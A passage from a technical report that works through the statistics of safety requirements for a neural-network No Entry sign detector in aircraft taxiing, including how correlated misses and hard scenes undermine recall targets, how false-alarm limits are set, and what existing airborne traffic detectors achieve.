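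By this calculation, a network that misses one image in 63 could meet a budget of one failure in a billion flight hours. An engineer should be suspicious of how achievable these targets look, because nearly all of that safety comes from multiplying miss probabilities, as in the AND gate for the coolant pumps. The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent.

### Changing the confirmation rule

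The choice of 6 detections is not part of the failure budget. The table shows the recall the network would need if the rule required a different number of detections, with the limit still at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

| Detections required in 12 images | Highest miss probability per image | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 70.1% |
| 5 | 17.3% | 82.7% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 87.6% |
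| 7 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 12 | 0.0017% | 99.998% |

Pai considers rules that require 5 to 7 detections and reads the limits on miss probability from a graph, getting 0.177 for 5 detections and 0.087 for 7. The formula gives slightly stricter limits of 0.173 and 0.083. A developer should use the formula, since a network that missed 8.7% of images under the 7-of-12 rule would exceed the budget by about a quarter.

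The same budget can therefore lead to a recall target of 51% or 99.998%, depending on the confirmation rule, so a recall target is meaningful only together with that rule. If the rule accepts a single detection, a network that misses almost half of all sign images is good enough, but one mistaken detection in an empty image also produces a false alarm.

The required recall also depends on the number of images. With seven images instead of 12, it would be 95% under a rule that requires four detections and 89.7% under one that requires three. A slower computer or a lower camera frame rate could thus make a network unacceptable even if its recall had not changed.

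Researchers in automated driving had already used a similar formula. *The missing link* (2021) develops a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for the part of a car that perceives its surroundings. It calculates the probability of at least 14 misperceived images in a drive of up to 55, again assuming independence. A longer sequence increases the risk because the failure threshold is fixed at 14 errors, so the calculation uses the longest sequence, which occurs at the highest starting speed of 11.11 metres per second (40 km/h). For the braking aircraft, more images would reduce the risk if the number of detections required stayed at 6. Engineers therefore have to work out which number of images is the worst case for their own rule.

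### The earlier paper's Poisson calculation

Pai reports that the 2024 paper derived a maximum miss probability of 0.19 per image, with 5 detections required. This means a recall of 0.81, compared with 0.9 in the revised version. The paper used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often events occur when there is no fixed maximum. Pai finds the justification for this choice weak and notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that the binomial distribution is more precise.

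The binomial distribution is the natural choice because 12 images can't contain more than 12 misses. For p = 0.19 and a 5-of-12 rule, it gives an encounter miss probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. That is twice the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, although it matches the component's budget before halving. An aircraft passing two signs per flight would miss an alert on about 8 in 10,000 flights.

A simple Poisson calculation would have led to a stricter recall target, so the Poisson distribution does not in itself explain the looser one. At p = 0.19, the average number of misses is 2.28. A Poisson distribution with this average gives a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻³ for eight or more misses, which is six times the binomial result.

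Only part of the difference between 0.81 and 0.9 comes from the mathematics. Under the 5-of-12 rule, the binomial formula gives a required recall of 82.7%. Requiring a sixth detection raises this to 87.6%, and Pai's safety margin brings it to 90%.

### What the derivation leaves out

**False positives.** Pai considers only taxiing in which a No Entry sign is present and assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for one, so every result is either a hit or a miss. The component's budget covers both false alarms and missed signs, but the derivation allocates all of it to missed signs. Pai accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic and suggests that a multinomial model, which allows more than two kinds of result per image, might fix this.

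False positives can also conceal misses. The confirmation rule counts detections without checking where in the image they are. If the network missed a sign but mistook a red billboard beside it for one in six images, the component would still alert the crew to a sign, and a test that checked only the alerts would record a success.

**Camera and data faults.** The derivation assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted, and that it shows the scene accurately. It also assumes that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that pre-processing adds nothing misleading. A fault in any of these could spoil all 12 images at once, and the confirmation rule would then offer no protection. If dirt made the lens useless on one flight in 1,000 and nobody noticed, the component would overlook at least one sign in 1,000, five times the limit, even with a perfect network. A full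 fault tree would need separate events for such faults, and their shares of the failure budget would leave less for the network.

The formula uses the same miss probability for all 12 images, although the sign is closer in the last image and appears nearly 30% wider than in the first. In a study of aircraft collision avoidance, *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) models a detection probability that depends strongly on the distance to the other aircraft, because a distant aircraft covers fewer pixels. It then counts near midair collisions in simulation. This method requires a simulation of the whole system, whereas Pai's formula requires only a few numbers.

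If misses are independent, using the average miss probability for all 12 images is cautious. For example, a network that misses 20% of the first six images and none of the last six has an average miss probability of 10%, but it can never miss more than six images, so it always confirms the sign.

The average must, however, come from images taken at the right distances. At top taxiing speed, the 12 images are taken 85 to 66 metres from the sign. The data requirements for the earlier classifier, listed in a 2023 paper by Dmitriev and colleagues, covered distances of 10 to 16 metres. At those distances a sign looks at least four times as wide, and an aircraft at 30 knots could no longer stop in time. A recall of 0.9 on such images would therefore be almost no evidence of how well the braking system works.

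The classifier's image size would also be a problem. If its camera had a 60-degree field of view, an image 128 pixels wide would cover about 98 metres at a distance of 85 metres, so a sign one metre wide would span little more than one pixel. The braking system would need much higher-resolution images or a narrower field of view before a recall of 0.9 was plausible.

The calculation assumes that the 12 images begin just as the sign comes within 85 metres. This works if the software checks the latest 12 results after every new image. If it divided the video into separate blocks of 12 instead, a sign could come into range halfway through a block. The network would then have to detect the sign in all six remaining images, because the next block would end too late for the aircraft to stop. Pai leaves longer and multiple image sequences for future work.

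## What happens when errors are correlated across images and scenes

The recall target of 0.9 for the sign detector is based on the assumption that a miss in one of the 12 images does not make a miss in the others more likely. The camera takes all 12 images within 1.2 seconds. The aircraft moves 19 metres in that time, but the sun, the weather, the dirt on the lens and the sign itself stay the same, so whatever caused a miss in the first image will often cause one in the twelfth.

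### Isolated errors and weak regions

Cima and colleagues give two explanations for a large error by the traffic detector on a single image, and these lead to opposite expectations about the error on the next image.

An error on one image may be isolated, because the network's output changes abruptly at that exact input. Changing one pixel might correct it. The next image always differs slightly, so after an isolated error it is no more likely than usual to produce another.

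Alternatively, the network may be weak on all images like this one, either because it had few such examples in training or because the task is harder on them. In one of their 12-megapixel pictures, a helicopter fills a single pixel. A tenth of a second later it will still fill about one pixel, so a network that missed it once will probably miss it again.

*Albireo* (2026), which describes a video detection system for small computers, calls a short-lived miss "detector flicker". An object's score drops below the decision threshold in one frame because of blur, a lighting change or partial obstruction, although the object is still visible. The system compensates by continuing to track an object it recently detected with confidence, but for no more than two frames in a row without a new detection. It then drops the object, because a longer gap could be either flicker or the object having left.

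Similarly, the sign detector's confirmation rule tolerates six misses in 12 images, which is ample for flicker but almost no help in regions where the detector is weak.

Weak regions often follow the boundaries of the training data. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a camera-based landing system that Daedalean studied with the FAA. The team checked its images against the system's intended conditions and found a gap for runways wider than 50 metres and too few desert backgrounds. Every image from an approach to a wide desert runway would fall in that gap, however many the camera took.

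### Adding correlation to the sign example

The binomial formula gives every sign the same miss probability p. The beta-binomial model gives each encounter its own miss probability q, which applies to all 12 images of that sign. Easy signs have a low q and hard signs a high one. Across encounters, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with an average of p. Two numbers set the shape of the curve:

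α = p × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

β = (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results for any two images of the same sign. It approaches 0 when all signs are equally hard, and 1 when the network finds each sign either in all its images or in none. The encounter miss probability becomes

m = Σ C(12, k) × B(k + α, 12 − k + β) ÷ B(α, β), for k from 7 to 12,

where B is the beta function, which most statistics software includes.

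With correlation ρ, once the network has missed a sign in one image, the probability that it misses the same sign in another image rises from p to p + ρ × (1 − p). The table keeps the average recall at 0.9 and the confirmation rule at 6 of 12. The last column shows the recall needed to bring the component back to its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

| Correlation ρ | Chance of a miss, given a miss in another image | Encounter miss probability at recall 0.9 | Recall that meets the limit |
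|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 87.6% |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 89.8% |
| 0.02 | 11.8% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 91.7% |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 96.1% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 99.98% |

A network with a recall of 0.9 exceeds the limit once ρ passes about 0.011, where a miss raises the chance of another miss from 10% to 11%. That difference would be hard to see in test results. Even at ρ = 0.02, where the component misses more than twice as many signs as the budget allows, the standard deviation of the number of misses per sign is 1.15, compared with 1.04 for independent images.

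Correlation also makes the recall target more sensitive to the failure budget. With independent images, a budget 100 times smaller only halved the share of images that the network could miss. At ρ = 0.1, the same reduction in budget, from a minor to a major failure condition, cuts that share from 0.88% to about 0.01%, so the required recall rises from 99.1% to 99.99%.

### Misses that come in runs

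The beta-binomial model assumes that errors are as strongly correlated between the first and twelfth images as between adjacent ones. In real video, the correlation is stronger between adjacent images. A simple Markov chain captures this by letting each result depend on the one before.

Suppose that the network misses a sign in 55% of images that follow a miss and in 5% of images that follow a hit. It still misses 10% of images overall. The correlation between neighbouring results is 0.5 and halves with each further image. Misses now come in runs that last 2.2 images on average, compared with 1.1 if they were independent. This looks like a minor blemish, but the component fails to confirm about 1.5% of signs, 76 times the limit. (The average correlation over all pairs of the 12 images is 0.15, and the beta-binomial formula gives a similar 1.7% for that value.)

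Rules that count consecutive misses are even more sensitive to correlation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of images independently, the probability of missing 14 given images in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. In the chain, it is 4 × 10⁻⁵, about four billion times higher.

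The landing study contains a similar calculation for a runway tracker that drops the runway after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that frames are independent, with six frames per second and 10% of them missed. They add that a complete assessment would include the correlations. Under their assumption, the tracker has a 1.6% chance of dropping the runway over five minutes if five misses are enough, and a chance of about one in six million if it takes ten. With the chain's short runs, the tracker would drop the runway about seven times in five minutes under the five-miss rule, and would have a 31% chance of dropping it under the ten-miss rule.

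### How long errors last in practice

The same study measured how long errors persist. Besides the network that finds the runway, the landing system has one that estimates six geometric quantities, such as the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's side lines would meet in the distance. Balduzzi and colleagues compared this network's errors at different moments of each approach and calculated an integrated autocorrelation time, which is roughly how long one must wait before a new error is independent of the last. Averaged over the real approaches in the training data, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five quantities they list, or 16 to 21 images at six frames per second.

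If misses of a No Entry sign lasted as long, the 12 images in 1.2 seconds would provide little more evidence than one image. The comparison is not exact, because a runway seen from kilometres away changes slowly, while the sign grows by nearly 30% between the first image and the last. The study also measured errors of position and angle, not missed objects. On the other hand, the three-second figure excludes any error that stays constant throughout an approach, because the calculation subtracts each approach's average error before comparing moments within it.

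*Following the Flow* (2026) shows the same clustering in detection itself. It studies the detection of small objects with event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. The existing detectors it tested tended to respond in bursts, with short stretches of frequent hits between long stretches with few. One of its measures is the longest run of consecutive misses, as a fraction of the time the target was present. This is more informative than recall for a safety engineer because it shows directly whether a run of misses could outlast the time available.

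Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025), in *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking*, found one cause of such gaps. They fitted a detection model from radar tracking to MOT-17, a public collection of street videos with marked pedestrians. The probability of detection depended on how much of the pedestrian was visible, and the relation was similar in all the videos. Practical versions of the model usually assume a constant probability, but the best constant for the older detector they used, 52.9%, did not fit the data. Someone who walks behind another person stays hidden for many frames, so a detector that depends on visibility will miss that person many times in a row. A parked vehicle could hide a runway sign in the same way.

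*TRIM* (2026) provides weaker, indirect evidence from a monitor that checks an object detector's internal values for signs of failure. If failures were independent from frame to frame, earlier frames should not help the monitor, but they do help slightly. With the monitor set to catch 95% of failures, using eight frames instead of one lowered its false-alarm rate from 82.6% to 77.4%.

### A few hard scenes can use the whole budget

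Gradual variation between signs is a mild form of correlation. Suppose instead that encounters are of two kinds. In 5% of them, perhaps because the sun is behind the sign, the network misses 90% of the images. If the average recall is still 0.9, the network misses 5.8% of the images in the other 95% of encounters.

In an easy encounter, the chance of seven or more misses is about one in a million. In a hard one it is 99.9%. The total is

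m = 0.05 × 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.0000013 ≈ 0.05.

The component overlooks about 5% of signs, which is 250 times the limit. The recall in the test report is 0.9, exactly as required.

Almost none of the failures come from easy signs, so improving the network on them would barely reduce the failure rate. The failure budget in effect limits how often hard scenes may occur. The next table shows that limit for scenes of different difficulty, assuming that the component never misses an easy sign.

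| Images missed in hard scenes | Signs missed in hard scenes | Largest permitted share of hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.39% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 0.52% |
| 50% | 39% | 0.052% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.020% |

Scenes in the last row must make up no more than one encounter in 5,000. If an airline used 100 airports equally often and the network failed on the signs at one of them, hard scenes would make up 1% of encounters, fifty times the limit.

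A very high recall doesn't remove the problem. A network might miss only 0.1% of images in ordinary scenes, but 90% in the one scene in 1,000 that is hard. Its average recall would be 99.8%, but it would overlook one sign in 1,000, which is five times the limit. A network with a recall of 88% would meet the limit if its misses were independent.

Even when the average recall and the correlation are fixed, the result depends on how difficulty is distributed across encounters. Suppose that one encounter in about 700 is hard, with 90% of its images missed, and that the average recall is again 0.9. The correlation between images of the same sign is then 0.01, for which the beta-binomial model gave 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, just inside the limit. But the two-scene calculation gives 1.45 × 10⁻³, seven times the limit. The two models have the same average and correlation, but the beta distribution spreads the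 difficulty smoothly over all signs, while the two-scene model concentrates it in a few. An engineer who fits a beta-binomial model to test data therefore still has to check for a small group of very bad encounters, which the smooth curve may not represent.

Developers can exclude some hard scenes from the operational design domain, but only those with conditions the crew or the aircraft can recognise beforehand, such as night or heavy snow. This leaves in the scenes where the network tends to fail on a sign that looks ordinary to a person.

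### Errors on unfamiliar runways

The landing study shows how much a change of scene can matter. Balduzzi and colleagues kept some runways out of the training data and compared the network's errors on those runways with its errors on the real training images. The table gives the median error in pixels, which half of the results stay within, and the 95th percentile, which 95% stay within. The threshold is the start of the landing surface.

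| Quantity | Median, training runways | Median, excluded runways | 95th percentile, training runways | 95th percentile, excluded runways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.6 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 130.2 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 1.6 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 292.4 |
| Threshold position | 1.6 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 312.5 |

The median horizontal error is about five times larger on the excluded runways, and the 95th percentile is twenty times larger. An average would hide much of this, because the estimate for a typical image is still fairly accurate and the largest errors grew the most. Errors in the network's angle estimates grew less, with 95th percentiles two to four times larger.

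These figures come from a model trained for 275 rounds. The developers typically allowed up to 1,000, so the figures don't describe a finished product. They also measure position, so nobody can convert them into a recall. But they show that an unfamiliar runway can be a weak region in Cima and colleagues' sense. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of its training runways and needed more runways, a simpler design or more variation in its training images.

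The network's reported uncertainty was also too low on the excluded runways. The network reports an uncertainty with each estimate, and about 68% of errors should fall within one reported standard deviation. On the training runways, 88% of the horizontal errors did. On the excluded runways, only 49% of the horizontal errors and 23% of the vertical errors did. The filter that smooths the landing guidance gives more weight to estimates with a low reported uncertainty, so on an unfamiliar runway it would give the network's estimates too much weight until touchdown.

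Flight tests in Florida were less discouraging. The aircraft flew seven approaches to a runway that was not in the training data. The system failed to lock on to it once, when several runways were in view, but it detected the failure and gave no guidance. On two other approaches it displayed the wrong height and distance because a database had the wrong size for the runway. The network didn't cause these errors, but they were correlated in the same way as errors from a hard scene, because one wrong entry makes every estimate that depends on it wrong for a whole approach. Seven approaches are enough to show that the system can work on a new runway, but too few to show whether it would fail on one runway in 5,000.

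To simulate the complete system, the study's researchers needed a distribution of the network's errors. They left one runway out of the data because its errors were strongly biased and would have skewed the result. They disclosed the exclusion, and the simulation was only a demonstration. In a real safety assessment, however, excluding the worst runway would remove the encounters that use up most of the failure budget.

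### Pai's defence of independence

Pai reasons that because the network keeps no memory of earlier images, its answers are correlated in the same way as the images. Pai still assumes independence and defends the assumption with two arguments.

The independence assumption is used only to set the requirements. Developers must check the finished component against them using realistic, correlated image sequences, and Pai rules out using the binomial model for that step.

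The other argument places random misses between the best case, in which the network finds every sign in every image, and the worst, in which it consistently misses a sign. Since the requirements follow mathematically from the budget when misses are random, Pai concludes that the requirements are the minimum a component needs, and that any behaviour "verified to meet or exceed the specified requirements" will also meet the budget.

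Whether this defence is right depends on which of the ten requirements in Pai's list the developers verify. One limits the average probability of missing a whole sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and another sets a minimum recall of 0.9 in tests. If the developers show on realistic sequences that the component meets the per-sign limit, then it meets the budget however correlated the errors are. The defence succeeds in this case because the per-sign limit is the budget restated for one encounter, which doesn't depend on errors being independent.

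The recall requirement did assume random behaviour. That this is a midpoint between Pai's two extremes does not justify the assumption, because some cases are worse than the midpoint. The network with 5% hard scenes is one of them. It has a recall of 0.9 and misses 250 times as many signs as allowed.

A short calculation shows how little recall guarantees without independence. The component misses a sign only if the network misses at least seven of its 12 images. If the network misses a share p of all images, there are on average 12p misses per sign, so the share of signs that the component misses can be at most

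m ≤ 12p ÷ 7.

With p = 0.1, a recall of 0.9, the fraction of signs missed can be anywhere from zero to 17%. It is zero if the misses are spread evenly, one or two per sign, and 17% if they fall in groups of exactly seven. Guaranteeing the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ whatever the correlation requires p to be at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, a recall of 99.988%.

That target would be safe but needlessly strict for many networks, because low recall does not always mean missed signs. A network that cannot read the sign in the three most distant images but always finds it in the other nine has a recall of only 75%, yet the component confirms every sign. A developer who applied Pai's recall requirement literally would reject this network.

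Applying Pai's tolerable miss ratio to every set of 12 images could exclude hard scenes, but it would also reject the network that the derivation describes. If developers read the ratio as an average, it does not protect against hard scenes.

An aircraft manufacturer may pass the recall figure to a network supplier who has no access to the confirmation rule or the aircraft. The supplier can then meet the contract and still deliver a network that makes the braking system exceed its failure budget many times over. The manufacturer would discover this only when testing whole encounters. A contract should therefore state the limit per sign and treat 0.9 as a rough figure for comparing early candidates.

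### Estimating correlation from test encounters

Developers can estimate the correlation if they group their test images by encounter. They count the misses for each sign and calculate the variance V of these counts. With 12 images per sign,

ρ ≈ (V ÷ (12 × p × (1 − p)) − 1) ÷ 11.

In the hypothetical test with 1,000 sign images and a recall of 95%, the formula gives a correlation of about −0.05 if the 50 misses fall on 50 different approaches. A negative value means the misses are spread more evenly than expected by chance. If 48 of the misses come from four approaches, the correlation is 0.96.

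A single value of ρ can still hide a small group of very hard scenes, so the average also needs to be broken down. Cima and colleagues ask developers to examine errors separately under different operating conditions, as Dalla Corte does with difficult subsets. For the braking system, this would mean separate results for each airport, sign design, sun direction and surface condition. The groups have to be based on conditions that vary in service, because a random split would put some images from every hard scene into each group and make the groups look alike.

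For systems with a tracker or an automatic response, engineers can include the correlation in a simulation. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses a perception error model, which describes the statistics of a detector's missed detections and measurement noise instead of reproducing the camera and the network. Such a model needs much less computation than a simulation with realistic images, but its results depend on the error statistics that engineers put in. If they draw each miss independently, the simulation will be too optimistic, as the binomial formula is. A chain like the one above would reproduce runs of misses, and drawing a separate difficulty for each encounter would reproduce hard scenes. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest finding the source of the correlation, including it in the analysis, or using filters designed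 for correlated errors.

Some clusters of misses matter more than others. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) rate a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose. They score each frame, then combine the scores over each object's track. On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds for a critical error. The method could help developers of the braking system find runs of misses that leave too little distance to stop. It would not give them a failure probability, and Kaul and colleagues warn that the scores do not replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it detects.

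## Setting the false-alarm limit and trading it against recall

The component needs a limit on how often it reports objects that are not there, as well as recall targets. A detector that reported a No Entry sign in every image would have 100% recall, but it would also warn the crew throughout every taxi.

### Why false alarms need their own branch

Pai's fault tree has one basic event for the learned component, which covers both missed signs and false alarms. Engineers can split it into two events under an OR gate and give each a share of the component's budget. The two need separate limits because they arise differently. The component can miss a sign only when one is present, about twice per flight, but any image of any taxi can produce a false alarm. The encounter rate therefore drops out of the conversion, and the limit is

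F ≤ B ÷ s,

where F is the false-alarm rate per flight hour, B is the share of the budget for false alarms, and s is the chance that a false alarm leads to the failure condition.

Both B and s depend on what the aircraft does with the report. If a false alarm only makes a pilot look up, assessors may class it as minor, as they did for the braking system's alert. With s = 1, the component is then allowed up to one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours.

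Too many alarms can also make a pilot ignore the real ones. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. As air traffic has grown, TCAS, which warns airliner crews of nearby aircraft, has issued many nuisance alerts about real aircraft that pose no danger. A false alarm, where there is no aircraft at all, can damage trust in the same way. That makes it harder to justify giving credit for the pilot's response to an alert in a safety assessment.

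An autonomous aircraft might dive to avoid something that does not exist. Suppose that one false alarm in 1,000 happens so close to the ground that the dive ends in a crash. The catastrophic limit then gives

F ≤ 10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour,

or one false alarm in a million flight hours. The FAA's restriction on single failures would probably rule out this design anyway. Designers can reduce s by restricting the manoeuvre. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, discourages descents at low altitude, according to Katz and colleagues. A needless manoeuvre higher up also carries some risk, because it takes the aircraft off its planned route and perhaps towards other traffic.

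Some requirements set no numerical limit on false alarms. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) sets a detection range of at least 20 nautical miles for aircraft that broadcast their position. For false alarms, its high-level requirement is only that the system "shall minimize" them, because needless manoeuvres could be disruptive or hazardous. A test can't show whether a system meets this requirement.

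### From alarms per hour to false positives per image

Amazon set a numerical limit in its 2021 Airborne Object Tracking Challenge, a competition to find aircraft in video from a single camera. According to the host platform, AIcrowd, software had to stay at or below 0.5 false alarms per hour to be ranked. If every false positive raised an alarm, the limit at 10 images per second (36,000 per hour) would be

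0.5 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per image,

or one false positive in 72,000 images.

A confirmation rule relaxes this limit enormously if false positives are isolated. Let f be the share of empty images with a false positive, and suppose that each image is independent of the others. Under a rule that requires K detections in the latest 12 images, a new alarm starts when the newest image raises the count from K − 1 to K. This happens at a rate of

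36,000 × C(11, K − 1) × f^K × (1 − f)^(13 − K) per hour.

With the 6-of-12 rule, a limit of 0.5 alarms per hour allows false positives in about 6% of images, over 4,000 times the share allowed without a rule. Making the limit 500 times stricter, at 10⁻³ per hour, lowers the allowed share only to about 2%. The invented sign detector produces false positives at that rate when set to its lower decision threshold. The rule would reduce its 720 false positives per hour of taxiing to one false alarm in about 1,100 hours.

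Like the recall target, this result assumes that errors are independent. A billboard that the network mistakes for a sign in all 12 images would cause a false alarm even under a 12-of-12 rule. If the budget allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ false alarms per flight, at most one flight in 5,000 can pass such a billboard. If one of an airline's 100 airports had such a billboard beside a busy taxiway, about 2% of flights would pass it, which is 100 times the limit.

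Developers also need to know how long false tracks last before they can convert a false-positive rate per image into alarms per hour. The Amazon challenge ranked single-image results separately, with a limit of 0.0005 false positives per image. That is 18 false positives per hour, 36 times the hourly limit for alarms. The hourly measure counts each false track once, however many images it lasts, so the two limits agree if the average false track lasts 36 images, or 3.6 seconds.

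### How satellite navigation receivers handle the same conversion

Aviation already has a method for turning an hourly alert limit into a limit for each sample. A satellite navigation receiver can check its position by calculating it several times, leaving out different satellites each time. If the results disagree by more than a threshold, a satellite may be faulty and the receiver may have to alert the crew. A lower threshold catches more faults but causes more false alerts.

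Standards therefore limit both missed faults and false alarms. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) lists criteria under which a receiver must detect a dangerous satellite fault with a probability of at least 0.999 and raise no more than 0.002 internal alarms per hour, true or false. For a newer generation of receivers, the ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1* starts from a limit of 8 × 10⁻⁶ interruptions per 15 seconds and allocates a fraction of that to false alerts, which gives false alarms their own branch of the failure budget.

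The conversion uses the number of effective samples, which is how many independent chances of an error a period contains. Joerger, Racelis and colleagues (2021), in *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM*, use 360 for one hour, based on the 10 seconds within which the receiver must raise an alert. Apart from a small correction for faults that the receiver does not monitor, their threshold is

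T = σ × Q⁻¹(C ÷ (2 × h × n)).

Here C is the hourly limit, h is the number of comparisons between positions, n is the number of effective samples, and σ is the standard deviation of the disagreement when all satellites work. Q⁻¹(x) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability x. (The 2 is there because the disagreement can go in either direction.)

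With a limit of 10⁻⁵ false alerts per hour, a single comparison and 360 effective samples per hour, each sample may cause a false alert with a probability of 10⁻⁵ ÷ 360, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. This puts the threshold at about 5.6 standard deviations. Treating the hour as one sample would lower the threshold to 4.4 and cause far too many false alerts. If every second were treated as independent, the threshold would rise to 5.9 and the receiver would miss more faults than necessary.

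Other researchers derive the number of samples from how long errors last. *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM* simulates correlated errors over an hour and compares the risk over that hour with the risk at a single moment. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) simulates errors with a time constant of 4 seconds for receiver tests. This gives many effectively independent chances of failure in an hour but few within the time allowed for an alert, so a receiver cannot simply average the errors away.

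A detector's developers could use the same idea. If false tracks last three seconds on average, an hour has about 1,200 effective samples, and a limit of 0.5 alarms per hour allows a false track to be present in about 0.04% of images. But the receiver's threshold also depends on errors being normally distributed with a known σ. Nobody has such a formula for the scores a network gives to billboards, so developers have to measure how often those scores exceed the threshold.

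### Meeting both limits with one detector

A higher decision threshold or a stricter confirmation rule reduces false alarms but increases missed signs, so the engineers have to find a combination of threshold and rule that satisfies both limits.

Suppose half of the braking component's budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight goes to missed signs and half to false alarms. With two signs per flight, the component may miss at most 10⁻⁴ of signs and raise at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ false alarms per flight. Suppose also that the aircraft taxis for 20 minutes per flight, which gives 12,000 images. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the hypothetical detector has a recall of 95% and false positives in 2% of empty images. At 0.8, recall falls to 90% and the false-positive rate to 0.4%. The table assumes that all errors are independent.

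| Detections required in 12 images | Signs missed, threshold 0.5 | False alarms per flight, threshold 0.5 | Signs missed, threshold 0.8 | False alarms per flight, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.26 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
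| 8 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻³ | below 10⁻¹² |

At the lower threshold, only the rule that requires seven detections meets both limits. At the higher threshold, the rules that require five or six detections meet both limits, but the rule that requires seven does not. A developer who set either the rule or the threshold before tuning the other could easily miss these combinations.

If misses of the same sign have a correlation of only 0.05 in the beta-binomial model, no confirmation rule meets both limits at either threshold, even if false positives remain independent. At the lower threshold, for example, the 7-of-12 rule would miss 1.4 × 10⁻³ of signs, 14 times the limit. A 5-of-12 rule would meet the limit on misses but raise a false alarm on about one flight in 90. The engineers would then need a better network, more images of each sign or a larger share of the budget.

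### What traffic detectors have achieved

An approaching aircraft gets closer while the software waits for more images. James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, measured this trade-off between false alarms and detection range for aircraft seen against the ground. Their network labels each pixel as aircraft or background, and the software reports an aircraft once aircraft pixels appear in nearly the same place in a set number of successive images. They tested it on ten head-on encounters filmed at about 15 images per second. When the software required 16 images, or about one second, it raised 48 false alarms per hour. When it required 31, it raised none and detected the other aircraft at 1,560 metres on average. Detection ranges were longer when it required fewer images.

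The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the ten encounters all took place within about 50 minutes on one afternoon. A system that averages one false alarm per hour could well have shown none in that time. James and colleagues also chose a run of 31 images because it was the shortest that gave no false alarms on those same recordings. They used runs of 15 to 22 images for their other recordings, which suggests that the right length depends on the scene. In one of those recordings, the network recognised a second aircraft only intermittently, so the rule that removed false alarms also stopped the software from reporting that aircraft.

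The Amazon challenge used far more data, about 164 hours of flight, and kept its test videos secret. An encounter counted as detected if the software tracked the other aircraft for at least three seconds, either before it came within 300 metres or at the start of the encounter. The baseline detector supplied to entrants found 66.9% of encounters. If the test encounters were typical of dangerous ones, missing a third of them would push the risk ratio above the 0.30 limit for small drones even with perfect avoidance. The challenge's limit of 0.5 false alarms per hour is 500 times the aviation limit for a minor failure condition.

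The scoring also ignored reports of some real objects. For example, it neither credited nor penalised a report of a labelled bird, although an aircraft might make a needless manoeuvre to avoid the bird.

Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*, built a detector with a second network that rechecks each detection and rejects those that do not look like aircraft. They tested it on part of Amazon's data and on their own flights. The last column below converts their results to hourly figures at 10 images per second.

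| Detector | Encounters detected | Recall per image | False positives per image | False positives per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 with a simple tracker | 88.7% | 33.3% | 0.0987 | 3,550 |
| SiamMOT, the challenge's baseline model | 93.8% | 42.5% | 0.0050 | 180 |
| AirTrack without the second network | 95.4% | 47.8% | 0.0111 | 400 |
| AirTrack with the second network | 96.4% | 46.3% | 0.0018 | 65 |

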